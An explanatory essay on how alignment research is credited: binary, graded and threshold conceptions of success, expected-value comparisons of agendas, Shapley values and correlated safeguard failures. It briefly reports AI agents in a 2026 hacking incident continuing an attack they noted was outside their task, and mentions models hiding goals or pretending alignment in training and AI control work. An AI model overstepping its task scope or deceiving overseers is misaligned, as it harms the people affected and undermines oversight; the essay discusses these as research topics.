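# Binary, graded and threshold conceptions of success in AI alignment research

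## What are the three ways of counting success?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable and hard to check. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure a machine has the purpose we really want. Developers now try to instil the right purposes mainly by training, rewarding a model for answers that people prefer or that fit a list of written principles. They rely on the model to apply what it learned to situations that were not in its training, but models sometimes fail to do this. In the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident of 2026, which the evaluation organisation METR investigated, AI agents noted that the attack was outside the scope of their task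 and continued with it.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three aims that researchers call alignment. Task Reliability means that an AI system does what people want it to do. Social Judiciousness means that its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover Avoidance means that the system does not steer the world toward outcomes people would reject. In the extreme case, a very capable system hides its goals until nobody can stop it. The same result can count as progress on one aim and a setback on another. For example, making a chatbot invent fewer facts is clear progress on Task Reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object because it also makes the system more competent.

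An alignment agenda is a research programme with a stated target problem and a method for attacking it. There are many such agendas, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts some 800 links under dozens of headings, most with a one-line statement of the aim. Researchers on unlearning try to delete specific knowledge or capabilities from a trained model. Researchers on debate set AI systems to argue against each other, because they expect true claims to be, in the limit, easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. Researchers on AI control start by assuming that the system is misaligned and trying to subvert its safeguards, and look for procedures that get useful work out of it anyway. Theorists of asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety process with enough data, training time and network capacity will produce a system that meets some specification.

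The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million in 2025, deliberately looks for research areas that its organisers think the field underrates. To choose among proposals, a funder like this would like to know the expected value of each one, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of a result worth V, and no value otherwise, has an expected value of 0.1V. But nobody can estimate that chance without first saying which result counts as success. Two researchers who agree on all the facts might still give different chances that debate will work. One might say 2 per cent, thinking of a proof that honest debaters always win, while the other might say 60 per cent, thinking of a useful drop in the errors that human judges miss.

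### What would it be to solve the problem?

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a fairly exact definition of success for the hardest version of the problem, aligning superintelligent AI. Such AI is vastly better than any human expert at almost any cognitive task. On this definition, people have solved the problem if four things are true. They have avoided a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power against the intentions of their users and designers and become the dominant actors on the planet. They have built superintelligent AI agents. They have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases or help in making the next generation of systems safe. And they can safely draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities.

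Solving the problem is only one way to avoid failure. People who never build superintelligent agents have avoided the problem, and nobody had built any when Carlsmith wrote. People who build them and keep control, but can safely use them only for a few jobs (such as mathematical research) or in very restrictive settings, have handled it. Either group might still get the main benefits by other means, such as narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls staying safe without those benefits a "costly non-failure", and would accept it if necessary.

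Carlsmith sets a lower bar for "solving" the problem than the word suggests. He does not require that the same safety methods work for the most powerful AI that physics allows, that a careful developer be able to keep pace with an utterly reckless one, or that safety last forever or even for the following few decades. Nor must the AI fully share the values its makers would hold after ideal reflection, a standard he calls "complete alignment". That standard makes sense if a superintelligence will pursue its goals without limit and beyond correction, so that any error in the goals ruins the future, but Carlsmith does not assume this. He leaves the other standards aside largely for a practical reason. Anyone who meets his definition has safe, superintelligent help with whatever remains, and if that help cannot find a safe way to go further, unaided humans would be very unlikely to find one.

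Others speak of solving alignment in a more final sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wants all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. Großmann takes this demand to assume that alignment can be solved once and for all, and objects that the requirements will keep shifting as AI systems change society.

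Even so, Carlsmith's definition is binary, since at any given time people have either met it or not. Research toward it can still have partial value, because how to credit research is a separate question from how to describe the outcome one hopes for. For example, a patient either survives or dies, but a drug that raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent is still worth having.

### Three ways to credit an agenda

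Let x be an agenda's progress on its target problem, from 0 for no progress to 1 for a full solution, and let V be the value of full success. Under the binary conception, an agenda is worth V if it solves its target problem (x = 1) and nothing otherwise. Under the graded conception, its value is proportional to its progress, so it is worth xV. The threshold conception uses the reliability r of the resulting AI system instead of x, and an agenda gets credit only if r reaches a required level t.

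| Conception | Value of the research | Where the credit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | V if x = 1, otherwise 0 | completing the agenda's own target |
| Graded | V × x | every step toward the target |
| Threshold | V if r ≥ t, otherwise 0 | a system that is reliable enough |

An agenda that stops at x = 0.9 is worth nothing on the binary conception and 0.9V on the graded one. On the threshold conception, x alone does not determine its value.

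*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Moorhouse, posting as finm, 2024) describes three kinds of problem. Giving cash to people in extreme poverty is graded, because as long as many people remain poor, the next 1 per cent of progress does about as much good as the last, even if everyone knows the effort will stop right after it. Building a railway is binary, because another 1 per cent of track is worthless if construction will stop for good before the line is complete. The builders can at least estimate the total effort to within a factor of two or three. Proving Fermat's last theorem, as Fermat himself might have seen it, is also binary, because ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth far less than all hundred if nobody ever finds the last one. But the effort it needs is much harder to predict, and could have been six more months or three more centuries. Moorhouse is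 mainly interested in how such uncertainty affects the value of extra effort, but the examples also show that the shape of a problem's payoff is separate from how predictable its difficulty is.

Moorhouse observes that x, the extent to which a problem is solved, can be measured by the effort spent on the problem or by the share of the achievable benefit that the work has already delivered. On the second measure, the graded conception is true by definition, and an unfinished proof has x = 0 because it has not yet delivered any benefit. The three conceptions can conflict only if x measures the work itself, such as lemmas proved, kinds of failure explained, or parts of a model's internal machinery understood. Whether the benefit rises in proportion to the work is then a real question, and the answer may differ between agendas.

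### What the threshold is a threshold of

Reliability is the probability that a system does not fail seriously over a stated number of uses or a stated period. If a system fails seriously once in 10,000 uses on average, and the failures are independent, its reliability is about 90 per cent over 1,000 uses and about 37 per cent over 10,000. A standard of "99.99 per cent safe" is therefore meaningless unless it states the number of uses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, which may no longer hold when the model or its tools change.

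Average performance does not distinguish minor failures from serious ones. An AI agent that spoils the formatting in one task out of a hundred has the same success rate as one that deletes a database equally often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, with separate measures for consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which shows that r has to be measured separately from average performance. The study covered ordinary variation and faults but not deliberate attacks or value alignment, so its scores do not measure how likely a system is to act against its users.

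A threshold can be set well short of perfection. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a model's intended behaviour as a set of separate requirements, each with its own measure of error and its own acceptable level of error. The model satisfies a requirement once its error is low enough, even if it is not zero. The open question is whether a model that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy others it has not seen.

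The threshold conception also differs from the binary one in that the threshold applies to the system as a whole, and several agendas may together make it reliable enough. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 forerunner of the Arb review, sketched a plan of this kind, in which developers "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". The dozen included training on human feedback, selecting data carefully, confining the system and partly automating alignment research. None of these needs to reach x = 1 for the combination to be good enough.

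The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. If two safeguards each catch 90 per cent of serious failures and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of failures get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 10 per cent get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so that multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer.

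A project can therefore succeed on the binary conception and fail on the threshold one, or the reverse. A theorist may prove the theorem the agenda set out to prove, about idealised agents that no real system resembles, and leave r unchanged. An interpretability team may abandon its goal of fully understanding a network but still produce a detector that raises a deployed system above the threshold. Credit is also hard to assign when success depends on several methods together. Suppose the required reliability is 99 per cent, that either of two methods alone brings a system to 97, and that both together bring it to 99.5. Each method then adds V if the other is also in place, and nothing otherwise. A funder who holds the threshold conception cannot value one proposal without guessing what everybody else will finish.

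### From effort to outcome

The path from research to safety has at least three steps, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. Effort has to produce knowledge, knowledge has to make some AI system more reliable, and greater reliability has to improve the outcome, which for the gravest risks means making a catastrophe less likely. Großmann argues that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and concludes that the whole pursuit of alignment is misguided. One can accept the premise without the conclusion. If the steps can fail separately, it is worth asking whether progress on each is smooth or comes in a jump.

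Proofs are the clearest case of effort producing knowledge all at once, and often nobody can say even roughly how far off a proof is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* puts the Goldbach conjecture and economical fusion power in this class. Much experimental work produces knowledge more gradually, since each experiment leaves a finding that others can use.

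Researchers who study the same networks disagree about how knowledge of a model leads to reliability. Some try to reverse-engineer the model by breaking it into working parts and describing what each part computes. Others practise what the *Shallow review* calls pragmatic interpretability. They give up on a complete account and build lightweight tools, such as probes that read a single property from the model's internal activity, which they expect will soon help to detect hidden goals. They are betting that a little understanding already brings some reliability. They could be wrong, because if a model can route its misbehaviour through whatever part of the network remains unexplained, knowledge might grow for years with little gain in reliability until the whole network is explained.

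One developer's success in making a system reliable may come too late to secure a good outcome. Carlsmith grants that an actor could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI is already loose, or while more reckless competitors hold most of the power. Großmann worries that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective once they compete and react to each other. Outcomes can also jump when reliability reaches a certain level, sometimes because a rule sets that level. If a regulator licenses only systems that meet a fixed level of reliability, improvements that fall short of it change nothing for users, because the system stays off the market.

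Two people can therefore both say that alignment is all-or-nothing and mean different things. One means that the theory is useless until it is complete, but may still be happy to fund experiments in the meantime. The other means that a superintelligence with nearly the right goals is about as dangerous as one with the wrong goals, and will doubt that those experiments are worthwhile even if they steadily produce findings.

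## How does each conception change the expected value of an agenda?

Two funders can agree on every forecast about two agendas and still rank them in opposite orders if they give different credit for partial progress. Suppose, for illustration, that agendas A and B each target a problem whose full solution would reduce the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 5 percentage points, say from 20 to 15 per cent. Agenda A is a broad experimental programme with a 10 per cent chance of solving its problem completely (progress of 1), a 30 per cent chance of reaching 0.8, a 40 per cent chance of reaching 0.4 and a 20 per cent chance of making no progress. Agenda B is an attempt to prove one theorem, with a 20 per cent chance of a full solution and an 80 per cent chance of no progress.

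Under the binary conception, only the chance of a full solution counts, so A is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points and B is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Under the graded conception, partial progress also counts. A's average progress is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5, so A is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, while B is still worth 1.0.

The threshold conception needs one more assumption to connect an agenda's progress with a system's reliability. Suppose the system becomes reliable enough once the agenda's progress reaches 0.7, whatever other researchers do. A has a 40 per cent chance of reaching 0.7, so it is worth 2.0 points. If the system needs progress of 0.9 instead, 0.8 is not enough, and A's value falls back to 0.5 points.

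| Conception | Agenda A | Agenda B | Better agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Graded | 2.5 | 1.0 | A |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Threshold at 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |

Agenda B has the same expected value under all three conceptions, because they differ only in how they value partial outcomes and B has none. A funder choosing between several attempted proofs therefore doesn't need to choose a conception. The choice matters when an agenda with many possible outcomes competes for funding with one that has only two.

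A's value under the threshold conception need not lie between its values under the other two. With a threshold of 0.3, A would be worth 4.0 points, more than under the graded conception, because even progress of 0.4 would earn full credit. A's value also depends heavily on where the threshold lies, and falls from 2.0 to 0.5 as soon as the threshold rises above 0.8. A funder who has no idea where the threshold lies might think every level between 0 and 1 equally likely. Progress of 0.8 then has an 80 per cent chance of being enough, progress of 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance, and A's expected value is 2.5 points, the same as under the graded conception. A funder can therefore believe that there is a sharp threshold and still calculate expected value as if success were graded.

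A funder may also be unsure which conception is right. If q is her confidence in the binary conception and the rest of her confidence goes to the graded one, A is worth 2.5 − 2q points and B is worth 1.0, so she should prefer B only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that partial progress is worthless. This threshold depends on the forecasts, and would fall to 25 per cent if B's chance of success were 40 per cent.

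### What is the unit of progress?

The graded conception is incomplete until someone specifies the unit of progress. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of failing seriously, and its developers can make it safer with a new training procedure and a monitor that blocks dangerous outputs. Each cuts the chance of failure tenfold, independently of the other. Applying one lowers the chance to 1 in 100, and adding the other lowers it to 1 in 1,000.

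Suppose a training procedure and a monitor each cut the chance of failure tenfold, and the chance starts at 10 per cent. Whichever is applied first lowers it to 1 per cent, a reduction of 9 percentage points. The second lowers it to 0.1 per cent, a reduction of 0.9 points. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two contributions are equal. Two people who both hold the graded conception could therefore differ tenfold about the value of the monitor relative to a training procedure already in place, because one measures in percentage points and the other in orders of magnitude.

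Percentage points seem the natural unit, since the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. But the probability has to cover the whole period that matters. Suppose the figures above are chances of failure per use, developers use the system 1,000 times, failures are independent, and any failure is a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is then 99.996 per cent with either method alone and about 63 per cent with both. The first method added now reduces the probability by 0.004 percentage points and the second by about 37, which reverses the order of their contributions.

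Orders of magnitude avoid this problem, because a tenfold cut in the chance of failure counts the same whatever the starting chance. (When failures are rare, this is nearly the same as counting in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) They describe a method's effect on the failure rate well, but they are a poor measure of how much good the method does. A cut from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 prevents far more harm than a cut from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, although both are tenfold.

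If the system must not fail more than 1 time in 1,000, the threshold conception applies. Using both methods then has full value and using either alone has none, because only the pair meets the requirement.

### Who gets the credit?

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The training procedure and the monitor are substitutes when the developers count percentage points for a single use, and complements when they must meet a requirement of 1 in 1,000. If the requirement is 1 in 100, either method alone meets it and the other adds nothing, so they are perfect substitutes.

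This affects how a funder should react to news about other people's work. Let V again be the value of full success, which here means meeting the 1 in 1,000 requirement. If the training procedure has a 30 per cent chance of being ready in time, the monitor has an expected value of 0.3V, and good news about the procedure raises that value. Measured in percentage points for a single use, the monitor's expected value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 9, or about 6.6 points. On this measure, the same good news lowers the monitor's value, which falls to 0.9 points if the procedure is certain to be ready.

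The usual way to credit a contributor is to compare the world with and without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, shows that these counterfactual credits often fail to add up to the total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so this method gives neither any credit, since the other would have invented it anyway. Conversely, when a project needs both of two donors, each can claim all the credit. The two safety methods show both errors. Together they save 9.9 percentage points, but removing either one would lose only 0.9, so their credits sum to 1.8. Under the 1 in 1,000 requirement, removing either one would lose everything, so their credits sum to 2V.

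Sempere recommends the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It gives each contributor a share equal to the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could have arrived. The monitor's share is ½ × 9 + ½ × 0.9 = 4.95 percentage points. The shares always add up to the total, and equal contributors get equal shares.

| How the benefit is counted | Added by the method that comes first | Added by the other | Shapley value of each |
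|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, single use | 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 |
| Orders of magnitude | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Requirement of 1 in 100 | V | 0 | V/2 |
| Requirement of 1 in 1,000 | 0 | V | V/2 |

Sempere also wants donors to choose projects by their Shapley values. In his example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects that each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. If each donor maximises counterfactual credit, both choose the joint project because each can claim all 15 units, and together they produce 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is 7.5, so donors who maximise Shapley value fund the separate projects.

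This works when both donors can still change their plans. If one has already paid into the joint project and can't withdraw the money, the other would add 15 units by joining and 10 by going alone. A donor who followed the Shapley value would go alone, leaving the joint project unfinished and producing the worse result. The Shapley value is a sensible way for a group to plan together or share credit afterwards, but a funder who must take everyone else's plans as given should ask what difference the grant would make.

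Either calculation requires knowing where the threshold is. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) discusses charities whose benefits are "lumpy", meaning that they arrive all at once when an effort reaches some scale. In its simple case, two farmers can lift a rock together but neither can lift it alone. Their Shapley values are equal, and anyone can work this out because two people are known to be enough. But someone campaigning against a harmful custom does not know how many families must abandon it before the rest follow, and so cannot calculate the value of persuading a few more. A safety requirement can raise the same difficulty. If the monitor and the training procedure bring a system to 1 in 1,000 and we later learn that 1 in 10,000 was necessary, the credit for each was always zero, unless another method closes the gap.

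Côté and Steuwer mainly criticize predicting the effect of the next dollar from the effect of the last one. This works well for bednets, but before a threshold is reached the prediction is always zero, however close the threshold is. An alignment funder who believed in a threshold but judged agendas by their measured effect on risk so far would make the same mistake, and would drop the monitor because the training procedure was unfinished.

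### When the methods fail together

All of this assumed that the two methods fail independently. That assumption matters more as the number of methods grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

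Real cases probably lie in between, and there the loss of value depends on how one measures the reduction in risk. Suppose that the failures left by the training procedure are unusually hard to spot, so the monitor catches only half of them instead of nine-tenths. The chance of failure with both methods is then 1 in 200. The pair lowers the chance of failure by 9.5 percentage points instead of 9.9, which is a small loss. In orders of magnitude, however, the monitor's contribution falls from 1 to about 0.3. Under the 1 in 1,000 requirement, the pair loses its entire value, because it had no margin and even a slight tendency for the two methods to fail together would have made it miss the requirement.

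A method that does worse when tested alone can therefore be the better one to add. A monitor that missed 20 per cent of failures of every kind, including those left by the training procedure, would look inferior in such a test, but adding it to the training procedure would reduce the chance of failure to 1 in 500. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that funders often prefer techniques that fail in different circumstances from existing ones, even over techniques with lower failure rates.

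To see which techniques those might be, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability, or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate has largely opposite weaknesses to representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think the two together could cover nearly all seven conditions. The main gap is that a model might behave well in training and generalise dangerously outside it, a weakness shared by six of the seven methods.

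Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by argument and call the analysis exploratory. It can show that two methods might fail together but not how often, and under a strict threshold a funder needs to know that frequency.

### What do published estimates assume?

People who estimate the value of alignment work have to settle these questions in their formulas, but they seldom discuss the choice. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released a cost-effectiveness model covering global health, animal welfare and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). A user enters a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges. For each set, the program randomly determines whether the project works. If it does, the program counts the project's full calculated value. Otherwise it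 counts zero, or a negative value if the project backfired.

That looks like the binary conception, but the size of the effect, which the model expresses as a proportional cut in yearly risk, can also vary from run to run. A user could therefore enter Agenda A in such a model either as a 10 per cent chance of a 5-point risk reduction, which gives an expected 0.5 points, or as an 80 per cent chance of some reduction, averaging about 3.1 points, which gives 2.5. The program would accept either, so the user picks the conception, perhaps without noticing. A shared requirement is harder to express, because the model values projects separately and draws each quantity independently of the others. Rethink Priorities told users that its default values should be "taken lightly". When one user questioned the success rates of its sample AI misalignment projects, it encouraged that user to change them.

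The designers could have multiplied every result by the chance of success, which gives the same average as deciding success at random in each run. They chose random outcomes to show how often a project would achieve nothing, which matters to people who dislike that prospect, as Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* explains. One can value work on existential risk only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or value a lower probability of catastrophe in itself. These are equivalent for someone who maximises expected value, since reducing risk by 5 percentage points is a 1 in 20 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but they differ for someone averse to making no difference. Suppose a person would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were at least 3 per cent. In one of the report's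 models, such a person should fund none of the existential-risk projects it considers if only prevented catastrophes count. If lower probabilities count in themselves, projects with a high chance of some effect and a low chance of backfiring can still be worthwhile, even for cautious funders. A funder can therefore give an agenda full credit for partial progress and still apply all-or-nothing accounting at the last step, by counting only prevented catastrophes.

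Simpler estimates divide the expected value of the whole field's work by the number of people in it. The middle scenario in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives the field a 50 per cent chance of reducing extinction risk by 5 per cent. With about 500 billion future years of life at stake, the expected gain is 12.5 billion years, or 5 million for each of 2,500 researchers. This counts only two outcomes, a 5 per cent reduction or none. If the less successful half of the possibilities averaged a 2 per cent reduction instead of none, the total would be 40 per cent higher and each researcher's share would be 7 million years. The Shapley value would also give equal shares if the researchers are interchangeable.

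Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, likewise assumed that alignment researchers have a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter. Taylor then divided that chance by the expected size of the field. A reader objected that this gives the average contribution, and that one more person adds less, because 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. For instance, if 1,000 researchers have a 10 per cent chance and 500 have 7 per cent, the second 500 add 0.006 percentage points each, against an average of 0.01. The objection is sound if researchers are substitutes, as they are when they work down a list of problems from easiest to hardest. But if success needs several complementary methods, a person who completes the last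 one adds more than the average.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* builds diminishing returns into the formula. It estimates that one additional career averts 49 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The estimate assumes that the field has 350 researchers, that 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. This is a graded conception of success in which each doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount, about 1.2 percentage points. The post describes its own models as "extremely naive and simple", and the logarithm is an assumption with no data behind it. That assumption makes the result depend heavily on the current headcount, since in a field of 3,500 the same career would avert about 5 microdooms.

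The economist Charles Jones uses a more careful version of the same idea to work out how much a country should spend against existential risk from AI of every kind. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supposes that total spending x lowers the risk according to

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is the effectiveness of the spending. In his baseline case the risk is 1 per cent, money can remove half of it, and spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of that half. The first such sum therefore lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points and the next by 0.125. Equal sums bring equal proportional cuts in the removable risk, just as each safety method brought a tenfold cut, and the benefit in percentage points shrinks every time. Jones finds that the best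 policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Over 10 million runs with varying assumptions, the average is 8.1 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective.

Jones finds the optimum by raising spending until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. The method suits his model, in which risk falls smoothly as spending rises, but it would mislead a planner who held the binary conception. If risk did not fall until a research programme was complete, the first dollar would bring no benefit, and a planner using this method would spend nothing even if the finished programme were worth well more than it cost. The planner would instead have to compare the total cost of finishing with the total benefit, and for most research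 nobody knows that cost.

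## What if nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Some research brings all its benefit at once, after an amount of effort that nobody can know beforehand. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to value such work in the Global Priorities Project's guide to problems of unknown difficulty. In his model, every problem has a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it completely. Any effort short of D brings no benefit, so the model starts from the binary conception. If people knew D, a graph of benefit against effort would be flat except for a single jump at D. Since they don't, they can only estimate the probability that a given amount of effort will be enough, and that probability rises smoothly with effort.

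### A step in an unknown place

Cotton-Barratt has in mind problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests that people should be no more than 30 per cent confident that the problem's difficulty, D, lies between X and 10X, for any X. Writing down a concrete description of human values passes this test, while giving a laptop to every child fails because the cost is large but fairly predictable.

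Beliefs this vague spread widely over a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt approximates them by a flat box between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. This is a log-uniform spread, in which each doubling of effort between x and y has the same probability of reaching D. The box is log(y/x) wide, and effort z covers log(z/x) of that width, so

chance of success by effort z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

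The derivative gives the chance that one more unit of effort at z solves the problem, as people would estimate it before starting. With natural logarithms, it is

1 / (z × log(y/x))

Once people have spent z without success, they know that D is greater than z. They can cut off the part of the box below z and scale up the rest so that its probabilities again add up to 1. The chance for the next unit then rises to

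1 / (z × log(y/z))

Suppose people believe that a problem will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years of work, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and they have spent 10,000 without success. The total required must then lie between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Doubling the work done to 20,000 person-years has a probability of log 2 / log 100, or about 15 per cent, of solving the problem, while adding only 100 person-years has a probability of about 0.2 per cent. If the upper limit were 100,000, doubling would have a 30 per cent chance of success, and if it were 10 million, a 10 per cent chance, so a hundredfold change in the upper limit changes the probability only threefold.

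The model is built on the assumption that the problem has a solution, and this has odd effects. In the example, failure raised the next doubling's chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, and a doubling that started from 500,000 person-years would be certain to succeed. Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying the chance of success by the probability that a solution exists, which falls as failures accumulate. If people initially thought the problem was 50 per cent likely to be soluble, 10,000 unsuccessful person-years would lower that to 40 per cent, and the next doubling would have a 6 per cent chance of success.

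Another option is a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. It gives the next unit of effort a chance of success of α/z, where z is the effort already spent and a larger α makes very high difficulties less likely. With α at about 0.23, every doubling of total effort has a 15 per cent chance of success, however many earlier doublings have failed. Both formulas divide by z, so another person-year is worth much less in a field that has already used 10,000 than in one that has used 100.

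The box is a poor model when people know something definite about the work. If a problem includes 1,000 units of routine labour on top of an unpredictable part, no effort below 1,000 units can succeed. If a slow but sure method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when effort reaches that level. Cotton-Barratt also warns against judging a whole problem by its first few parts, since a single sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty.

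### Why a single best guess misleads

Replacing the whole range with one best guess can misstate the value of a group's work. Suppose other people will bring the total from 10,000 to 20,000 person-years before some deadline, and one group can add another 2,000. If the group's best guess for D is 21,000, its work seems to decide whether the problem is solved, and so to be worth V, the full value of success. If its best guess is 100,000, the work seems worthless.

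If the group believes the problem could take anywhere from 10,000 to 1,000,000 person-years, its spread of belief implies a 15 per cent chance that others solve it without the group, a 2 per cent chance that the group's 2,000 person-years make the difference, and an 83 per cent chance that it stays unsolved anyway. The group's work is therefore worth 0.02V, where V is the value of solving the problem. A single best guess that the group's work would be just enough to tip the balance overstates its value fiftyfold, an error that appeals to anyone who hopes to make the decisive contribution. A best guess that the problem is out of reach hides the chance that it is easier than it looks, and might persuade the group to give up worthwhile work.

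A payoff with a single step can therefore justify small, graded estimates of what extra effort is worth. Even so, in 98 cases out of 100 the group will not have affected whether anyone solved the problem in time, and its partial results have no value in the model. Under the graded conception, a funder should see benefits along the way, but a funder who holds the binary conception and doesn't know D should expect none until the end. That funder can't conclude from a lack of earlier benefits that the grant was a mistake.

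### Solving the problem sooner

The calculation so far treats success as something that either happens by a deadline or doesn't. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that extra work usually makes a solution arrive sooner, because others would eventually have found it. If the solution arrives in a year when the field is putting in R units of effort, one extra unit today brings it forward by 1/R of a year. In a field of 1,000 people, an extra person-year brings it forward by about nine hours. If a solution yields benefits every year, as a new source of energy would, the extra work is almost certain to produce a small gain, rather than having a tiny chance of producing a huge one, provided the problem is soluble and the others keep working.

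Under some simplifying assumptions, mainly that spending on the problem grows steadily and does not react to the extra contribution, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of another dollar as

(B / R) × p / log(y/z)

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is now the current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. He tries it on nuclear fusion, with rough figures of $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits, and a 50 per cent chance of success before total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then brings about $22 of benefit.

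Alignment research has something like a deadline, since a solution that arrives after a catastrophe is useless. Finding a solution sooner prevents the catastrophe only if it moves the solution from after the deadline to before it. But nobody knows the deadline either. If a dangerous AI system is equally likely to appear at any moment in a given decade, and the solution will also arrive in that decade, finding the solution nine hours sooner has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the date, like uncertainty about the difficulty, makes the expected benefit increase gradually with progress.

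### One hard problem or many?

In these examples only the forecast is smooth, and the result is still a single jump. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many separate problems can have smooth results as well. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 10 person-years each, ten that take about 100 and ten that take about 1,000, and that all thirty are equally valuable. If researchers solve the easiest ones first, the three groups take about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 person-years. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds roughly the same benefit, a pattern Cotton-Barratt calls the law of logarithmic returns.

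The law holds fairly well even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field that works on 200 problems at once, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort, the value of another unit fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that the law predicts. With only 100 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.4, because researchers could concentrate on the few that remained. A companion essay, *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), finds support for the law in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress.

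The argument assumes that benefit and difficulty are largely unrelated, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The second assumption may well be false for alignment. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because the models of the time were not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI developer Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. If most of the value lies in solving that problem, solving a dozen others could bring a funder little closer to what she is paying for. But she will see the steady returns that the law predicts if each of the dozen solutions prevents some harm of its own.

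### What does failure reveal?

Years of failure might mean that a problem is very hard, or only that people chose a bad approach. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who faces both possibilities. The solver can spend resources to think up new approaches, which may be sound or flawed, and divides her effort among those she has. Sound approaches eventually produce a solution, sooner on average if the problem is easy, while flawed ones never do. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50 per cent chance of being hard, in which case sound approaches work half as fast.

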